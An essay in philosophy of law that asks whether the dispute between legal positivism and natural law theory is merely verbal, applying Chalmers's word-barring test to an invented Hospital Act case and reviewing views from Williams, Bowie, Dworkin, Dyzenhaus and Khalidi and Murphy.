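# Is the Dispute Between Legal Positivism and Natural Law Merely Verbal?

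## What do positivists and natural lawyers disagree about?

Legal positivism and natural law theory are the two best-known positions in the philosophy of law, and philosophers have debated them since Jeremy Bentham attacked the English jurist William Blackstone in 1776. Legal positivists hold that the law of a place ultimately depends only on social facts, such as what the legislature enacted, what the courts ruled, and which rules officials accept in practice. Their opponents hold that it also depends on moral considerations. Some writers suspect that the two sides agree about everything that matters and differ only over what to call "law". Whether they are right depends a good deal on which disagreement they mean, because people have argued about several different questions under these two names.

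An invented case helps to separate three questions. A parliament, following its constitution, passes a Hospital Act that forbids all hospitals to treat members of a certain religious minority. The official gazette prints the Act and the police enforce it. A man from the minority arrives at an emergency ward with a burst appendix. Is the Act law? If the doctor operates and is prosecuted, how should the judge decide? Should the doctor obey the Act? People who have answered one of these questions often assume they have answered all three.

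### Law, judging and obedience

In *What Makes Law* (2014), the philosopher Liam Murphy carefully separates the question of what the law is from the question of how judges should decide cases. The first is about what Ronald Dworkin, the most important recent opponent of positivism, called the grounds of law, meaning the facts that make statements about the content of the law true. To answer the second, a judge needs a theory of adjudication, which is an account of what she may properly consider in reaching a decision. She can usually decide a case without settling which of those considerations were already law.

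Murphy's example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a formally valid will left an estate to the testator's murderer. The majority appealed to old maxims of the common law and to what the legislature would have intended had it thought of such a case. The dissenters stuck to the literal words of the statutes. Dworkin took the judges to be arguing about what the law already was. Murphy replies that we do not know whether they were, because they did not say. They plainly disagreed about how to decide the case, but the majority did not need to say whether it thought its maxims were already part of New York law or thought it was adding to that law.

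He also frames the philosophical dispute as a question about whether a conscientious judge who rightly relies on a moral consideration is only applying existing law or also making some new law. Stricter positivists say she is also making new law, and Dworkin says she is not. Put like that, the dispute is about how to describe what judges do, so it is understandable that people wonder whether it is about anything. Murphy's first answer is that anyone who has to say what the law is, as opposed to deciding a case, cannot avoid taking a side. A law professor is in that position if the hospital asks her whether the Act is in force.

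Being a positivist commits someone to an answer to the question about law, but not to an answer to either of the others. Gardner (2001), in *Legal Positivism*, reduces the view to the proposition that, in any legal system, whether a norm is legally valid depends on its sources and never on its merits. A norm has a source, roughly, if some relevant person or body announced, practised, enforced or otherwise engaged with it. The excluded merits include those of the source, so whether a king was noble makes no difference to the validity of his decrees. Gardner calls this proposition normatively inert. Someone who already has a duty to find out the law of Indiana can use it to work out where to look, but it gives her no reason to do anything about what she finds.

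Critics have nonetheless often assumed that positivists want judges to apply the rules and ignore the merits of the case. Gardner points out that this follows from positivism only if judges must decide cases by applying valid law and nothing else, which positivists have special reason to doubt. Human beings make legal norms and cannot foresee every case, so some norms will be indeterminate and some will conflict. A judge who has to decide anyway must then look at the merits. As for obedience, Gardner holds that anarchists are typically positivists. They object to all legal norms because somebody laid them down, and that objection applies to all law only if being laid down is what makes a norm law. So a positivist can call the Hospital Act law and still think it would be monstrous for the judge to convict or for the doctor to turn the man away.

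Positivists may disagree among themselves about the Act if the constitution forbids statutes that violate human dignity. Inclusive positivists hold that the country can then have a moral test of legal validity, because its officials happen to accept one, and they may conclude that the Act was void from the start. Exclusive positivists, including Gardner, think such a clause gives judges the task of making a moral judgment. On their view, the Act presumably remains law until a court strikes it down. Without any such clause or practice, both kinds of positivist say that the Hospital Act is law.

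### The other camp, and two ways of bringing morality in

The opposing view is harder to identify. Bix (2000), in *On the Dividing Line between Natural Law Theory and Legal Positivism*, points out that most natural law theory, over its many centuries, has been moral, religious and political thought. When its adherents discuss human law, they mostly ask what a good legislator should enact and when a good citizen has to obey. Someone can believe all of that, including that there are objective moral truths, and still agree with positivists about what makes a statute valid.

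Liam Murphy also objects to the label "natural law", because in the past century or so many people have used it for the view that an unjust law is impossible, and he doubts that anyone ever held that view. Blackstone can sound as though he did, but elsewhere he acknowledges that unjust laws exist. The alternatives are not much better. "Legal moralism" already names a position on whether the state may enforce morality for its own sake, and "law as integrity" is Dworkin's name for his own theory. That leaves "nonpositivism", the view that moral considerations are always among the grounds of law. The word is strictly too broad, since one could deny that social facts are the only grounds of law without holding that the others are moral, but Murphy sees no plausible candidate besides social facts and morality.

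Nonpositivists bring morality in at one of two places. On the view Murphy calls the moral filter, we identify enactments much as a positivist would, then deny that the worst of them are law. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch came to this view after the Third Reich, having concluded that positivism was partly to blame for how far Germans obeyed Nazi law. A German court later relied on his view in the case of border guards who had killed people at the Berlin Wall. Philip Soper, a more recent defender, excludes only directives so unjust that nothing could justify the state in enforcing them by coercion, so ordinary unjust statutes still count as law. The Hospital Act is presumably unjust enough to be excluded. On this view it never became law, and the man with the appendix still has any legal right to treatment he had before parliament voted.

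On the moral reading, morality helps determine the law in every case, routine or wicked. Dworkin, its main proponent, described three stages of interpretation in *Law's Empire* (1986). Interpreters first collect the statutes and rulings that everyone takes to be law. They then look for the general principles that fit this record and best justify it, and people's legal rights and duties are whatever follows from those principles. Finally, they return to the record and may reject as mistakes any items that the principles cannot accommodate.

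How a Dworkinian should treat the Hospital Act depends on the rest of the country's law. If other statutes and rulings treat patients as equals, the Act is a good candidate for being treated as a mistake, although a recent, explicit statute from an elected parliament is hard to dismiss, because there is a democratic case for giving legislatures the last word. If persecution runs through the whole code, there may be nothing in it worth showing in its best light. Murphy thinks the natural course for the nonpositivist is then to reject all of this material as a source of legal rights and duties.

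The suspicion of a merely verbal dispute bites much harder on the filter. A positivist and a follower of Radbruch can agree about the content of every tolerable statute. They can agree that parliament passed the Hospital Act, that it is an outrage, and that the doctor should operate. It is hard to see what remains between them except whether the outrage gets the name "law". (Possibly something does remain; the appearance is not yet a proof.)

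On the moral reading, the two sides disagree about more than outrageous laws. Murphy asks whether New York violated its own constitution in 1995 by excluding same-sex couples from marriage. Someone who looks only at legal sources will probably answer that those sources had not settled the question by then, that the state's highest court settled it against the couples in 2006, and that the legislature changed the law in 2011. Someone who reads the equal protection clause in its morally best light may answer that the exclusion was unlawful all along, so the 2006 ruling was a mistake and the 2011 statute was strictly unnecessary. Removing a few wicked statutes from the first account of New York law would not turn it into the second.

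A sceptic can still claim that one party uses "law" for the record and the other for the record's best justification. Dworkin denied this, arguing that lawyers who argue in this way share a concept of law. Whether or not he was right, the sceptic has far more to translate here than with the filter. Murphy also finds the moral reading more plausible than the filter, because once morality helps determine the content of law, there seems to be no reason to consider it only when the law would otherwise be very bad.

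### "An unjust law is no law"

Lawyers most often associate the natural law tradition with the slogan *lex iniusta non est lex*, an unjust law is no law. Taken literally, it means that an unjust enactment is legally invalid and so not part of the law. Filter theorists accept this only for grossly unjust enactments. But the slogan can also mean that an unjust enactment is law, though defective as law, just as a watch that loses ten minutes an hour is still a watch.

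Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian to whom people usually trace the maxim, wrote passages that support each reading. He calls unjust laws "acts of violence rather than laws" and cites Augustine in support. He then adds that such laws do not bind in conscience except to avoid scandal or disorder, an exception that would be odd if they were not laws at all. Elsewhere he calls a human law that departs from the natural law "a corruption of law". John Finnis, the leading contemporary natural law theorist, takes Aquinas to accept that unjust human law is human law, but not law in the fullest sense. Liam Murphy agrees with Finnis and adds that Aquinas was less concerned with validity than with what human law ought to be and when people must obey it.

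Mark C. Murphy, a natural law theorist and a different philosopher from Liam Murphy, defends the second reading. He thinks law as such is supposed to give people decisive reasons to comply, and a law that gives them no such reasons is defective by law's own standard. Liam Murphy is not a natural law theorist and finds no compelling argument for preferring either camp.

A positivist can accept that the Hospital Act is defective as law. The Act is law because it has the right source, and whether it succeeds as law is a separate question. Gardner observes that most European languages have two words where English has one, such as *lex* and *ius* in Latin or *Gesetz* and *Recht* in German. Positivists explain what makes something *lex*. Their account is compatible with the further claim that *lex* ought also to be *ius*, morally binding law, and that it fails when it is not. Gardner even counts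 Finnis among those who take the positivist thesis for granted, though without much excitement.

Bix calls the maxim true and somewhat banal if it means only that unjust laws do not create moral obligations to obey in the way that just laws do. Mark C. Murphy's version is less banal because it includes the claim that law has a built-in standard, which the Hospital Act fails to meet. Many positivists would reject that claim, but their positivism does not require them to.

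### One quarrel or many?

Bix concludes that the two camps now mostly agree on the validity of unjust official acts. That describes Finnis and his allies accurately, but the filter theorists less so. Kramer (2024), in *There Is No Such Thing as the Separability Thesis*, reports that a moral test for legal validity is still prominent in antipositivist writing.

Kramer mainly objects, though, to talk of "the separability thesis", as if positivists asserted and their opponents denied a single proposition about law and morality. He argues that the question whether law is inherently moral changes with what morality is contrasted with. If morality is contrasted with things that moral concepts do not fit, like the forces inside a helium atom, everybody agrees that law is moral, because everybody thinks laws can be judged good or bad. If it is contrasted with immorality, people disagree about validity,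 as they long have, and also about whether every working legal system does some good merely by keeping order or by applying its rules as written. If it is contrasted with empirical fact, the issue is whether finding out what the law is always takes moral judgment.

When morality is contrasted with prudence, the argument is about motives. Some natural law theorists hold that officials could have no credible self-interested reason to keep to the rule of law. Kramer thinks a repressive regime may have strong ones. The ministers behind the Hospital Act, for example, might follow published rules scrupulously because orderly persecution serves them better. Distinguishing senses of "the rule of law" helps even here, since Kramer grants that his opponents are largely right about it as a liberal-democratic ideal, but thinks they are wrong about it as the bare conditions for having a legal system.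 But the distinction doesn't settle what rulers have reason to do.

Kramer therefore objects when the philosopher David Plunkett says the core of the debate is whether social facts alone, or social and moral facts together, determine the law. Gardner would side with Plunkett at least in picking out a single thesis. He dismisses as absurd the claim, supposedly central to positivism, that law and morality have no necessary connection, if only because both necessarily contain valid norms. Part of this disagreement is surely over the word "positivism", and Gardner himself says that in philosophical argument it does not matter which proposition gets which name. Neither Kramer nor Gardner thinks that a moral test of validity is part of the nature of law.

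Bix would locate the substantive disagreement in method. H. L. A. Hart, the English positivist, held that a theorist should describe a legal system from the standpoint of people who accept its rules, whatever their motives. Finnis narrows the standpoint to that of people who follow the law because, and only when, it morally obliges them, and who judge well whether it does. Hart's theorist can describe law without judging its worth, while Finnis's theorist has to make moral judgments before she can say what law is. The two could agree that the Hospital Act is valid but wicked, and still disagree about whether anyone can understand what a statute is without knowing what purpose a good statute serves.

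## How can one tell whether a dispute is merely verbal?

William James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), describes a camping party arguing about an imagined squirrel. It clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree trying to see it, but it moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them, with its belly always towards him. The man goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split over whether he also goes round the squirrel. James told them it depended on what they meant by "going round" the squirrel. If they meant passing to the north of it, then east, south and west, the man does go round it. If they meant being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not.

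The campers agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment and which way each faces. Their dispute is verbal because they disagree only about whether to call this "going round". Once they separate the two senses of the phrase, they have nothing left to argue about, although one or two of the more heated campers called James's answer a "shuffling evasion" and insisted that they had meant plain English "round".

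Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. It would therefore help to have a test for whether the dispute over legal positivism, which has gone on since Bentham, is merely verbal. James asked what practical difference it would make if one side were right, and called a dispute idle if it would make none. But some idle disputes are not verbal. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines people arguing about whether the first 10^100 digits of pi include an odd or an even number of odd digits. The answer normally makes no practical difference, yet they are not arguing about a word. So even if positivists and their opponents would have judges do exactly the same things, they might still disagree about more than the word "law".

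### Barring the word

On Chalmers's account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what some word in it means, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on who is having it. Two people might agree that the man circles some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse. They could then argue over the same sentence as the campers, but their dispute would be about zoology. Likewise, whether a dispute over "The Hospital Act is law" is verbal depends on what else the particular positivist and opponent believe.

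Two people can also have a verbal dispute even if they mean the same thing by the word. Suppose both campers intend "go round" in whatever sense English speakers use it, and there is only one such sense. Then one camper is right and the other is wrong, but they disagree only about what the phrase means in English. So if Chalmers is right, the dispute about law could be verbal even if Dworkin is correct that lawyers share a concept of law.

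Chalmers's method of elimination bars the parties from using the disputed word. They then look for a sentence without that word that they still disagree about, and not just verbally. If they find one that is part of the original dispute, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If they cannot find one, it was wholly verbal, apart from one kind of exception. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will find it much harder to say what else they disagree about.

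Almost any two people disagree about something, so the test must specify when the new disagreement counts as part of the old one. Chalmers's rough answer is that it counts if agreeing on whether the new sentence is true or false would lead reasonable parties to agree on the old one, without simply settling how to use the barred word. For example, astronomers might disagree about whether scientific terms should have whichever meaning is most useful to science. Resolving that could well resolve their argument about Pluto, but only by settling what to call a planet, so it does not count as part of that argument.

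Chalmers calls his variant for questions of the form "What is X?" the subscript gambit. The parties give each definition its own label, stop using the unlabelled word, and see whether they still disagree about anything. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1) and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom-2). They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, and then they should discuss that. Or they may agree about everything that each kind of freedom makes possible, in which case they only disagreed about which kind to call "freedom". Chalmers lists "What is law?" among the questions that he thinks attract a mix of verbal and real disputes, but he does not work through that example.

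### The Hospital Act without "law"

Suppose a positivist and an opponent are not allowed to use the words "law", "legal" or "lawful". They can still agree that the members of parliament voted for the Hospital Act by the procedure that officials there accept, that the police enforce it, and that a doctor who operates risks prison. They can also agree that the Act is wicked, that the doctor should operate anyway, and that judges and other officials should refuse to apply the Act.

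Neither theory rules this out. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, points out that natural lawyers count social facts among the most important determinants of law, which is why unjust law is a puzzle for them. A positivist might still think that a judge should apply the Act or resign. Her disagreement with her opponent would then be real, but she could have the same disagreement with another positivist.

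The first kind of opponent holds the moral filter. Let law-1 be whatever has the right source, and law-2 be law-1 minus anything so unjust that the state could never be justified in enforcing it. Both parties can agree that the Hospital Act is law-1 but not law-2. They may still disagree about whether a later government may punish the police who enforced the Act, or whether parliament's vote gave the doctor even a slight reason to obey. These are serious questions, but whatever answers the two came to agree on, the positivist would still call the Act law, because she never thought its status as law depended on them. Neither question is therefore part of the original dispute by Chalmers's condition.

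A post on the Cambridge University Press blog suggests a better candidate. It discusses an imaginary Eldest Child Act, which requires parents to kill their eldest child or pay a nominal fine. The author thinks this would not be law, because an enactment so repugnant could never win general acceptance and so could not guide behaviour as law does. Whether people would go along with an enactment is a question of fact that can be asked without the word "law". But the police already enforce the Hospital Act, and most citizens do not belong to the minority and might comply without much thought, so the parties have no particular reason to disagree about whether people would go along with it. It is hard to find anything else they might disagree about, so their dispute looks wholly verbal.

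The filter theorist may object that he was asking which of law-1 and law-2 is really law, much as the hotter campers were asking about "round" in plain English. Chalmers replies that linguists or psychologists can find out which sense fits the way people talk or think. Beyond that, he cannot see what the question means or why its answer would matter. Some philosophers answer that any true belief, including one about law, is worth having for its own sake. Chalmers thinks that someone who already knows everything about law-1 and law-2 gains no significant understanding from the extra belief, and that it would be fetishistic to value it. His argument is persuasive about the filter, at least when the parties already agree about what everyone should do.

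The test is harder to apply to the moral reading, because it is not obvious how to define law-2. *Does Law 'Exist'?* (Nye 2022) applies Chalmers's subscripts and concludes that the dispute is verbal. It defines law-2 as source-based norms plus some set of moral principles. But the legal theorist Crummey warns against describing Dworkin's law as rules with principles added, since that makes sense only if one already accepts the positivist approach that Dworkin rejects. A Dworkinian would rather define law-2 as the rights and duties that follow from the best justification of the country's past decisions.

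The parties could then argue for a long time about whether the Hospital Act contributes anything to law-2. But two Dworkinians could have the same argument, and a positivist could join in without giving up anything she believes about law. A long argument about this question therefore does not show that the two camps disagree.

They may have a real disagreement about law-1. If the doctor does not operate, but stops the man's pain and sends him to a hospital across the border, has she treated him in the sense that the Act forbids? Positivists accept that the text and the votes leave some cases like this open. A Dworkinian may go further and say that the text and the votes never settle a case by themselves, because it always takes moral argument to show how much weight the words, the legislators' intentions and the purpose of the Act should have. If so, social facts alone would not fix any requirements,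 and law-1 would be empty. The two sides can disagree about that without using the word "law", and positivists who became convinced of it would have a serious problem for their view. Chalmers, discussing a different example, grants that a dispute about which meanings are available is less obviously verbal than one about which meaning people use.

This does not quite meet his condition, though. Even if the Dworkinian came to accept that social facts fix some requirements, he could still refuse to call those requirements the law. The dispute is then partly verbal and partly about what social facts can do.

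Those who hold that unjust law is defective law agree with the positivist that the Hospital Act is law. But agreement can also be merely verbal, as Chalmers notes, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* describes natural law theory as accepting two ways of speaking of law, as a sheer fact of power and practice, and as a set of reasons for action that are often sound. Someone who says "The Hospital Act is law" in the first way agrees with the positivist. If he adds that the Act is defective as law, he is also speaking of law in the second way.

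The parties can dispute the added claim without using the word "law". They can ask whether a directive that gives people no good reason to comply falls short by a standard of its own, as a blunt knife does, or only by moral standards that people bring to it. Mark C. Murphy and many positivists could still disagree about this even if they agreed on every use of "law". So the defender of defective law, who seemed to agree with the positivist, still has something to dispute with her once the word is removed. The filter theorist has the least left to dispute, despite flatly contradicting her about the Act.

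### Where the test needs care

The parties can easily replace a barred word with a synonym without noticing. If they cannot say that the Act is law, they may argue about whether it is valid. Finnis, in a passage quoted in *The Practical Difference Between Natural-Law Theory and Legal Positivism* (1985), insists that the natural law tradition grants legal validity to iniquitous rules, since it speaks of "unjust laws". A filter theorist denies that such rules are valid, so the two sides are repeating their argument about "law". Chalmers's remedy is to bar undisputed synonyms and closely related words from the start, and to repeat the test on any new word that looks suspicious.

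"Legal obligation" needs the same treatment. Someone who says the Act puts the doctor under a legal obligation to turn the man away may mean that officials will treat her as bound and punish her if she refuses, which both parties accept. Or the speaker may mean that she morally ought to turn the man away, which both deny. If the speaker means something else, he should explain it without using "legal". Some nonpositivists can do this, because they think legal obligations are a kind of moral obligation. They can ask which moral obligations people have because of what parliaments and courts have done, and that is not a question about words. Chalmers admits that people sometimes disagree about which terms are relatives of the barred one, and this may be such a case.

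A second difficulty is that the test is better at showing that a dispute is verbal than at showing that it is not. Chalmers presents it as a heuristic, not a definition. On his account, if no real disagreement remains, the dispute was wholly verbal, leaving aside the exception. But a remaining disagreement does not prove that the dispute was more than verbal. Sometimes two people mean different things by a word and also disagree about a related fact, and agreeing about the fact would lead them to accept the same sentence while still meaning different things by the word. This does not trouble Chalmers much, since the parties get a better question to discuss either way. But it is a reason to be cautious about saying how much of the argument over the moral reading was about "law".

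Verbal disputes are not always pointless. Chalmers points out that calling an act "torture" affects how people regard it, and that money may depend on what a word in a contract covers. If the doctor's insurance pays only for "lawful" treatment, she has reason to care whether the Act is law, even though the answer depends on what "lawful" means in her policy. Plunkett (2017), in *Negotiating the Meaning of "Law"*, thinks legal philosophers are sometimes arguing about what "law" should mean, and that such an argument need not be merely verbal even if positivism is true of law-1 and false of law-2.

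The test has an exception for concepts too basic to restate in other terms. If two people disagree about whether an act is right, they can bar the word "right" and argue about what one ought to do, then bar "ought" as well, and so on until they run out of moral words. They may then agree about every other feature of the act and have no way to express their disagreement, but it would be rash to conclude that it was only about words. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock. He suggests the moral "ought", consciousness and existence as candidates, but says he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts. Some philosophers think there are none, only a web of related words, and he admits he cannot refute them.

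Chalmers mentions "law" alongside "cause" as a concept that certain philosophers may regard as bedrock, but he appears to mean laws of nature. He thinks people can only rarely claim that a concept is bedrock. If two people disagree about whether an object is a car but agree about everything else concerning it, nobody supposes that they have reached a deep fact about cars. "Law" seems more like "car" than like "ought". The parties to the Hospital Act still had plenty to say without the word, and if they agree about what was done, what will happen and what everyone should do, it is hard to see what deeper fact they could be missing. A nonpositivist who thinks that legal obligations are moral obligations may well reach bedrock eventually, but the bedrock concept will be "ought" rather than "law".

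## Who has called the dispute verbal, and what did each claim?

People called the dispute over law verbal long before Chalmers devised his test. Glanville Williams, an English legal scholar, wrote in 1945 that it was "a verbal dispute, and nothing else". Liam Murphy quotes him in *Disagreement in Practical Philosophy* (2014), a chapter of *What Makes Law*, and thinks many others before and since have shared this view. But several of the writers who seem to agree with Williams were talking about only part of the dispute. Murphy and the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer do not share his view, though a reader could easily think they do.

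### Williams and Bowie

Williams's article "International Law and the Controversy Concerning the Word 'Law'" addresses a long-running argument among lawyers about whether the rules between states are really law, given that no world government enacts or enforces them. He complained that the literature on the meaning of the word was enormous, and that anyone who tried to define it would end up in a metaphysical maze. He argued that scholars could escape the maze by recognising that such controversies are verbal and therefore "wholly unreal", and could then get on with more substantive questions.

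He also called the word "law" a symbol, which suggests how he thought about definition. A symbol means whatever people use it to mean. Someone who defines it can report how people use it or propose a new use, but cannot discover a meaning independent of use, just as James's campers could not have discovered what going round a squirrel really is. If Williams reasoned this way, the authors in the maze were looking for a nonexistent fact that would make one definition of law the correct one.

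Williams's argument is fairly convincing on the question in his title, whether international law is "law". Two lawyers can agree about which treaties a state has signed, how often states keep them, and what happens to a state that ignores a ruling. If they still disagree about whether this is "law", it is hard to say what they disagree about. Schauer, in *Lawness* (2018), cites Williams on this question and reaches much the same conclusion. Schauer would describe how closely international law resembles a typical national system. It has specialist lawyers and officials who accept its rules, but no elaborate system of enforcement. He doubts that anything more needs saying about whether it is "really" law.

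Murphy is less sure, even here. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Is International Law Law, and Other Questions*, he says he is wary of "What is X?" questions, but he thinks there must be some difference between a binding treaty and an agreement that the parties say has no legal force. He tentatively suggests that people regard the enforcement of law as legitimate in principle, even when nobody enforces it. One can ask whether enforcing a treaty would be legitimate without using the word "law", so there may be a real question close to the verbal one.

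A positivist and a Dworkinian agree that New York has law but disagree about what determines its content. Their dispute is not about whether international law is law, so Williams's argument extends to it only if it also disappears once they give up the word "law". As the Hospital Act example showed, the dispute over the moral filter more or less disappears, but the dispute over the moral reading perhaps does not.

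Murphy rejects Williams's verdict for a different reason. He argues that if it matters what the law is, and he thinks it clearly does, then it matters how we determine the law's content. This isn't enough to answer Williams, because a dispute can be important and still be verbal, like the one over the wording of the doctor's insurance policy. Murphy published a better argument six years later.

The philosopher Norman Bowie made a milder claim than Williams. He held that the chief issue between the two camps is semantic, namely whether passing some moral test is part of the meaning of "law". He did not think this made the issue pointless, and he worked out some consequences of adopting each definition to give people grounds for choosing between them, and ultimately between positivism and natural law.

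According to a reply in the same journal, Bowie simplified the debate considerably and laid much of the confusion to rest. He did this, on the reply's account, by reconstructing parts of Hart's positivism and setting aside parts of the natural law theory of Lon Fuller, an American contemporary of Hart, as irrelevant to the debate. But Fuller thought that a system of rules is not a legal system if, for example, the rules are wholly secret or impossible to follow. That is at least partly a claim about what it takes to govern people by rules. If one sets such claims aside at the start, it is not surprising that the remaining issue looks semantic.

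Bowie's formula also fits the moral filter much better than the moral reading, because only the filter is a test that an enactment passes or fails. The moral reading needs a separate argument.

### Dworkin on evil law

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin, who spent most of his career attacking positivism, described the ancient problem of evil law as "close to a verbal dispute". Suppose a judge has to decide whether to enforce a hideous statute. Everyone agrees that she should not, so Dworkin thought little depended on whether we say the reason is that the statute is unjust or that it is not law. He added that the problem had almost no practical importance, despite its prominence in seminars on legal theory.

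Dworkin could not have said the same about ordinary hard cases, because he thought the judge's choice of justifying principles can determine which party wins them. In the same book he argued that law is not a separate system from morality. He wrote that legal rights are those political rights that people can have courts enforce on demand, without further legislation. A positivist who rejects this disagrees with him about more than how to use the word "law". Dworkin's remark therefore covers only the part of the debate where he thought both sides give the judge the same advice.

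Dyzenhaus explains how Dworkin came to this view. Dworkin had earlier admitted that settled law can conflict with people's moral rights. A judge facing such a conflict could lie about what the law was, resign, or stay on and appeal to morality without much hope of success. Hart thought Dworkin had conceded the whole argument by admitting this. In his view, if legal rights can be wicked, they are not a kind of moral right, and only the truism that good law has a moral justification and evil law does not remained of Dworkin's position.

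Dworkin answered with an analogy. Suppose an employer promises a friend that he will fire another employee, who has done nothing wrong. To work out exactly what he promised, we may have to consider the mistaken idea of friendship that led him to promise it. But any reason he has to keep the promise comes from the morality of promising, not from his idea of friendship. In the same way, a judge can use wicked principles to work out what a wicked statute requires without supposing that those principles give her a reason to enforce it. What the statute requires is a question about the grounds of law, while whether she has a reason to enforce it is a question about what Dworkin called the force of law, meaning how far a true statement of law justifies coercion.

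Once Dworkin had separated these questions, he thought it mattered much less whether one said that an evil statute was not law or that it was law without moral force, though one description was sometimes better than the other. He thought Nazi edicts had no moral force, so a judge who had to apply them faced only the prudential question of what would happen to her if she refused. The Fugitive Slave Acts required judges in the northern United States to send people who had escaped from slavery back to it, but the Acts came from a system that Dworkin thought legitimate enough to create political obligations in general. He therefore thought the slaveholders' claims had some moral force, although human rights easily outweighed it.

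Dworkin preferred to call the Acts valid law that was too unjust to enforce, because this explains why the judges felt they faced a moral dilemma. That is presumably why he said only that the dispute was *close* to verbal. Calling only the Acts law, and not the Nazi edicts, can convey that the Acts had some moral weight and the edicts had none, but one could also say this directly, without the word "law".

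Dyzenhaus objects that judges in both systems faced a dilemma if they had moral convictions against the rules they were asked to apply. Those rules had been produced by procedures that each judge's system recognised, and a judge's job is to apply whatever those procedures produce. Dworkin could not remove this dilemma by declaring that Nazi edicts had no moral force.

Dyzenhaus then turns to Dworkin's own account of legitimacy. Dworkin held that a government is illegitimate for a particular person if it does not recognise, even in the abstract, that his fate matters as much as anyone else's, though his fellow citizens may still have to obey the fair laws that keep their society going. If the government behind the Hospital Act is of this sort, Dworkin can say either that the Act is law for the man with the burst appendix but gives him no moral reason to do anything, or that it is not law for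 him, even though it came from the same parliament, by the same procedure, as the laws that bind everyone else. Dyzenhaus thinks this becomes a practical problem for judges, who may have to apply something they must regard as law to a person who has no reason to regard it as law.

Dyzenhaus's history of the debate also casts doubt on the claim that everyone agrees about what the judge should do. In 1958 Hart thought that people should disobey sufficiently evil laws, but apparently not that judges could refuse to apply them. He discussed the case of a German woman who had reported her husband for insulting Hitler and later argued in her defence that Nazi statutes had made his remarks a crime. If she was to be punished, Hart wanted the legislature to pass an openly retroactive law first. By 1961 he was saying that a law could be too iniquitous "to be applied or obeyed".

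In 1984 a South African law professor who followed Dworkin urged the country's liberal judges to resign. He thought the best theory of apartheid law was a white supremacist one, and that judges had a legal duty to apply it. All of these writers condemned the laws in question but disagreed about what a judge could properly do with them.

This does not quite show that positivists and nonpositivists must disagree about evil law, because Hart changed his mind about judges and remained a positivist. Dyzenhaus's best reply is that Hart could not explain why the judge should be troubled. Hart thought she had a legal duty to apply the law but insisted that this duty had no necessary moral content, so it is unclear why it should weigh against her conscience. Other positivists may have a better account of her duty, and they could give it without denying that the statute is law.

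Dyzenhaus's own solution borrows from Fuller. He thinks that a statute denying a group equal standing violates principles that belong to law itself, so a judge who must uphold it can protest on legal as well as moral grounds. He compares this with the United Kingdom's Human Rights Act 1998. A court that cannot interpret a statute compatibly with human rights can declare it incompatible, and the government or Parliament may then amend it or do nothing. Such a court accepts that the statute is law but does more than call it unjust, a third option that Dworkin's choice between "unjust" and "not law" omits.

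### Liam Murphy

In *Disagreement about the kind law*, Khalidi and Murphy (2020) say at the outset that the disagreement is "substantive rather than merely verbal", although they also argue that "law" is ambiguous and that some questions about what the law requires have no answer. Murphy can still sound like a sceptic, because he thinks arguments are very unlikely to bring either camp over to the other. Before his work with Khalidi, a philosopher, he told Marshall that he was inclined to think no compelling argument could show that we all share the same concept of law, and that there was a fairly wide consensus that legal philosophy needed to move beyond the debate.

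Khalidi and Murphy agree that it is tempting to call the dispute verbal, because positivists and nonpositivists start from such different pictures of law that each side simply reacts differently to any test case. They know of only two arguments with the right form to get past this impasse. One is by the positivist Joseph Raz, who begins with the idea that law necessarily claims authority. He argues that law could not have authority unless people could find out what it requires without moral argument, so positivism must be true. The other is by Dworkin, who begins with the idea of legality and reaches the opposite conclusion. Khalidi and Murphy think that in each case anyone who already holds the opposing picture of law will find some premise incredible.

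Khalidi and Murphy say the argument does not make it impossible to talk about law, because the two concepts give the same result in the vast majority of cases. For example, people disagree about whether moral reasoning is needed to establish that the law against murder is consistent with the equal protection clause of the United States Constitution, but nobody thinks the law violates the clause. Khalidi and Murphy propose that a statement about the law is true if it is true on both concepts, false if it is false on both, and that there is no fact of the matter where the concepts give different answers.

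Khalidi and Murphy adapt this proposal from a standard treatment of vague words. A man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line, so "He is bald" is true of him even though nobody has drawn it. The claim that New York's marriage law was already unconstitutional in 1995 seems more like calling a man with thinning hair bald. If the two concepts give different answers about it, Khalidi and Murphy would have to say that the claim has no settled truth value.

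Philosophers disagree about morality as stubbornly as they do about law, but few conclude that moral questions have no answers where the theories diverge. Some consequentialists think it would in principle be right to kill one person and use his organs to save five, which horrifies most other people. Khalidi and Murphy think it would be preposterous to say that neither side can be right. They give two reasons for treating law differently. First, far more considerations bear on moral questions, so there is more hope that a new argument will change someone's mind. Second, the nature of law, unlike that of morality, is largely up to us.

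This second reason is also their main argument against calling the dispute verbal. There can be poverty in a society where nobody has the concept of poverty, but a society cannot keep using money for long without the concept of money. A particular banknote is still money, though, even if it falls through the floorboards at the printing works and nobody ever sees it. Khalidi and Murphy think that law is like money. Officials need a concept of law to distinguish legal rules from religious rules or etiquette, though a particular legal rule can exist without anyone noticing it. If officials have different concepts of law, they may therefore create different legal norms, whereas what the campers mean by "round" makes no difference to what the squirrel does.

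Suppose people start to disagree about whether a party that raises money for a political candidate can be a cocktail party. Khalidi and Murphy would conclude that there are two kinds of cocktail party, and nobody need mind. With law, people do mind, because everyone assumes that there is only one kind. Officials do not announce that something is the law "in the positivist sense", and it would be a radical change if they began to. Convergence could only come from conversion. If everyone came to see the law as positivists do, positivism would be true, and likewise for nonpositivism. (Murphy would prefer the first, but does not expect it to happen.)

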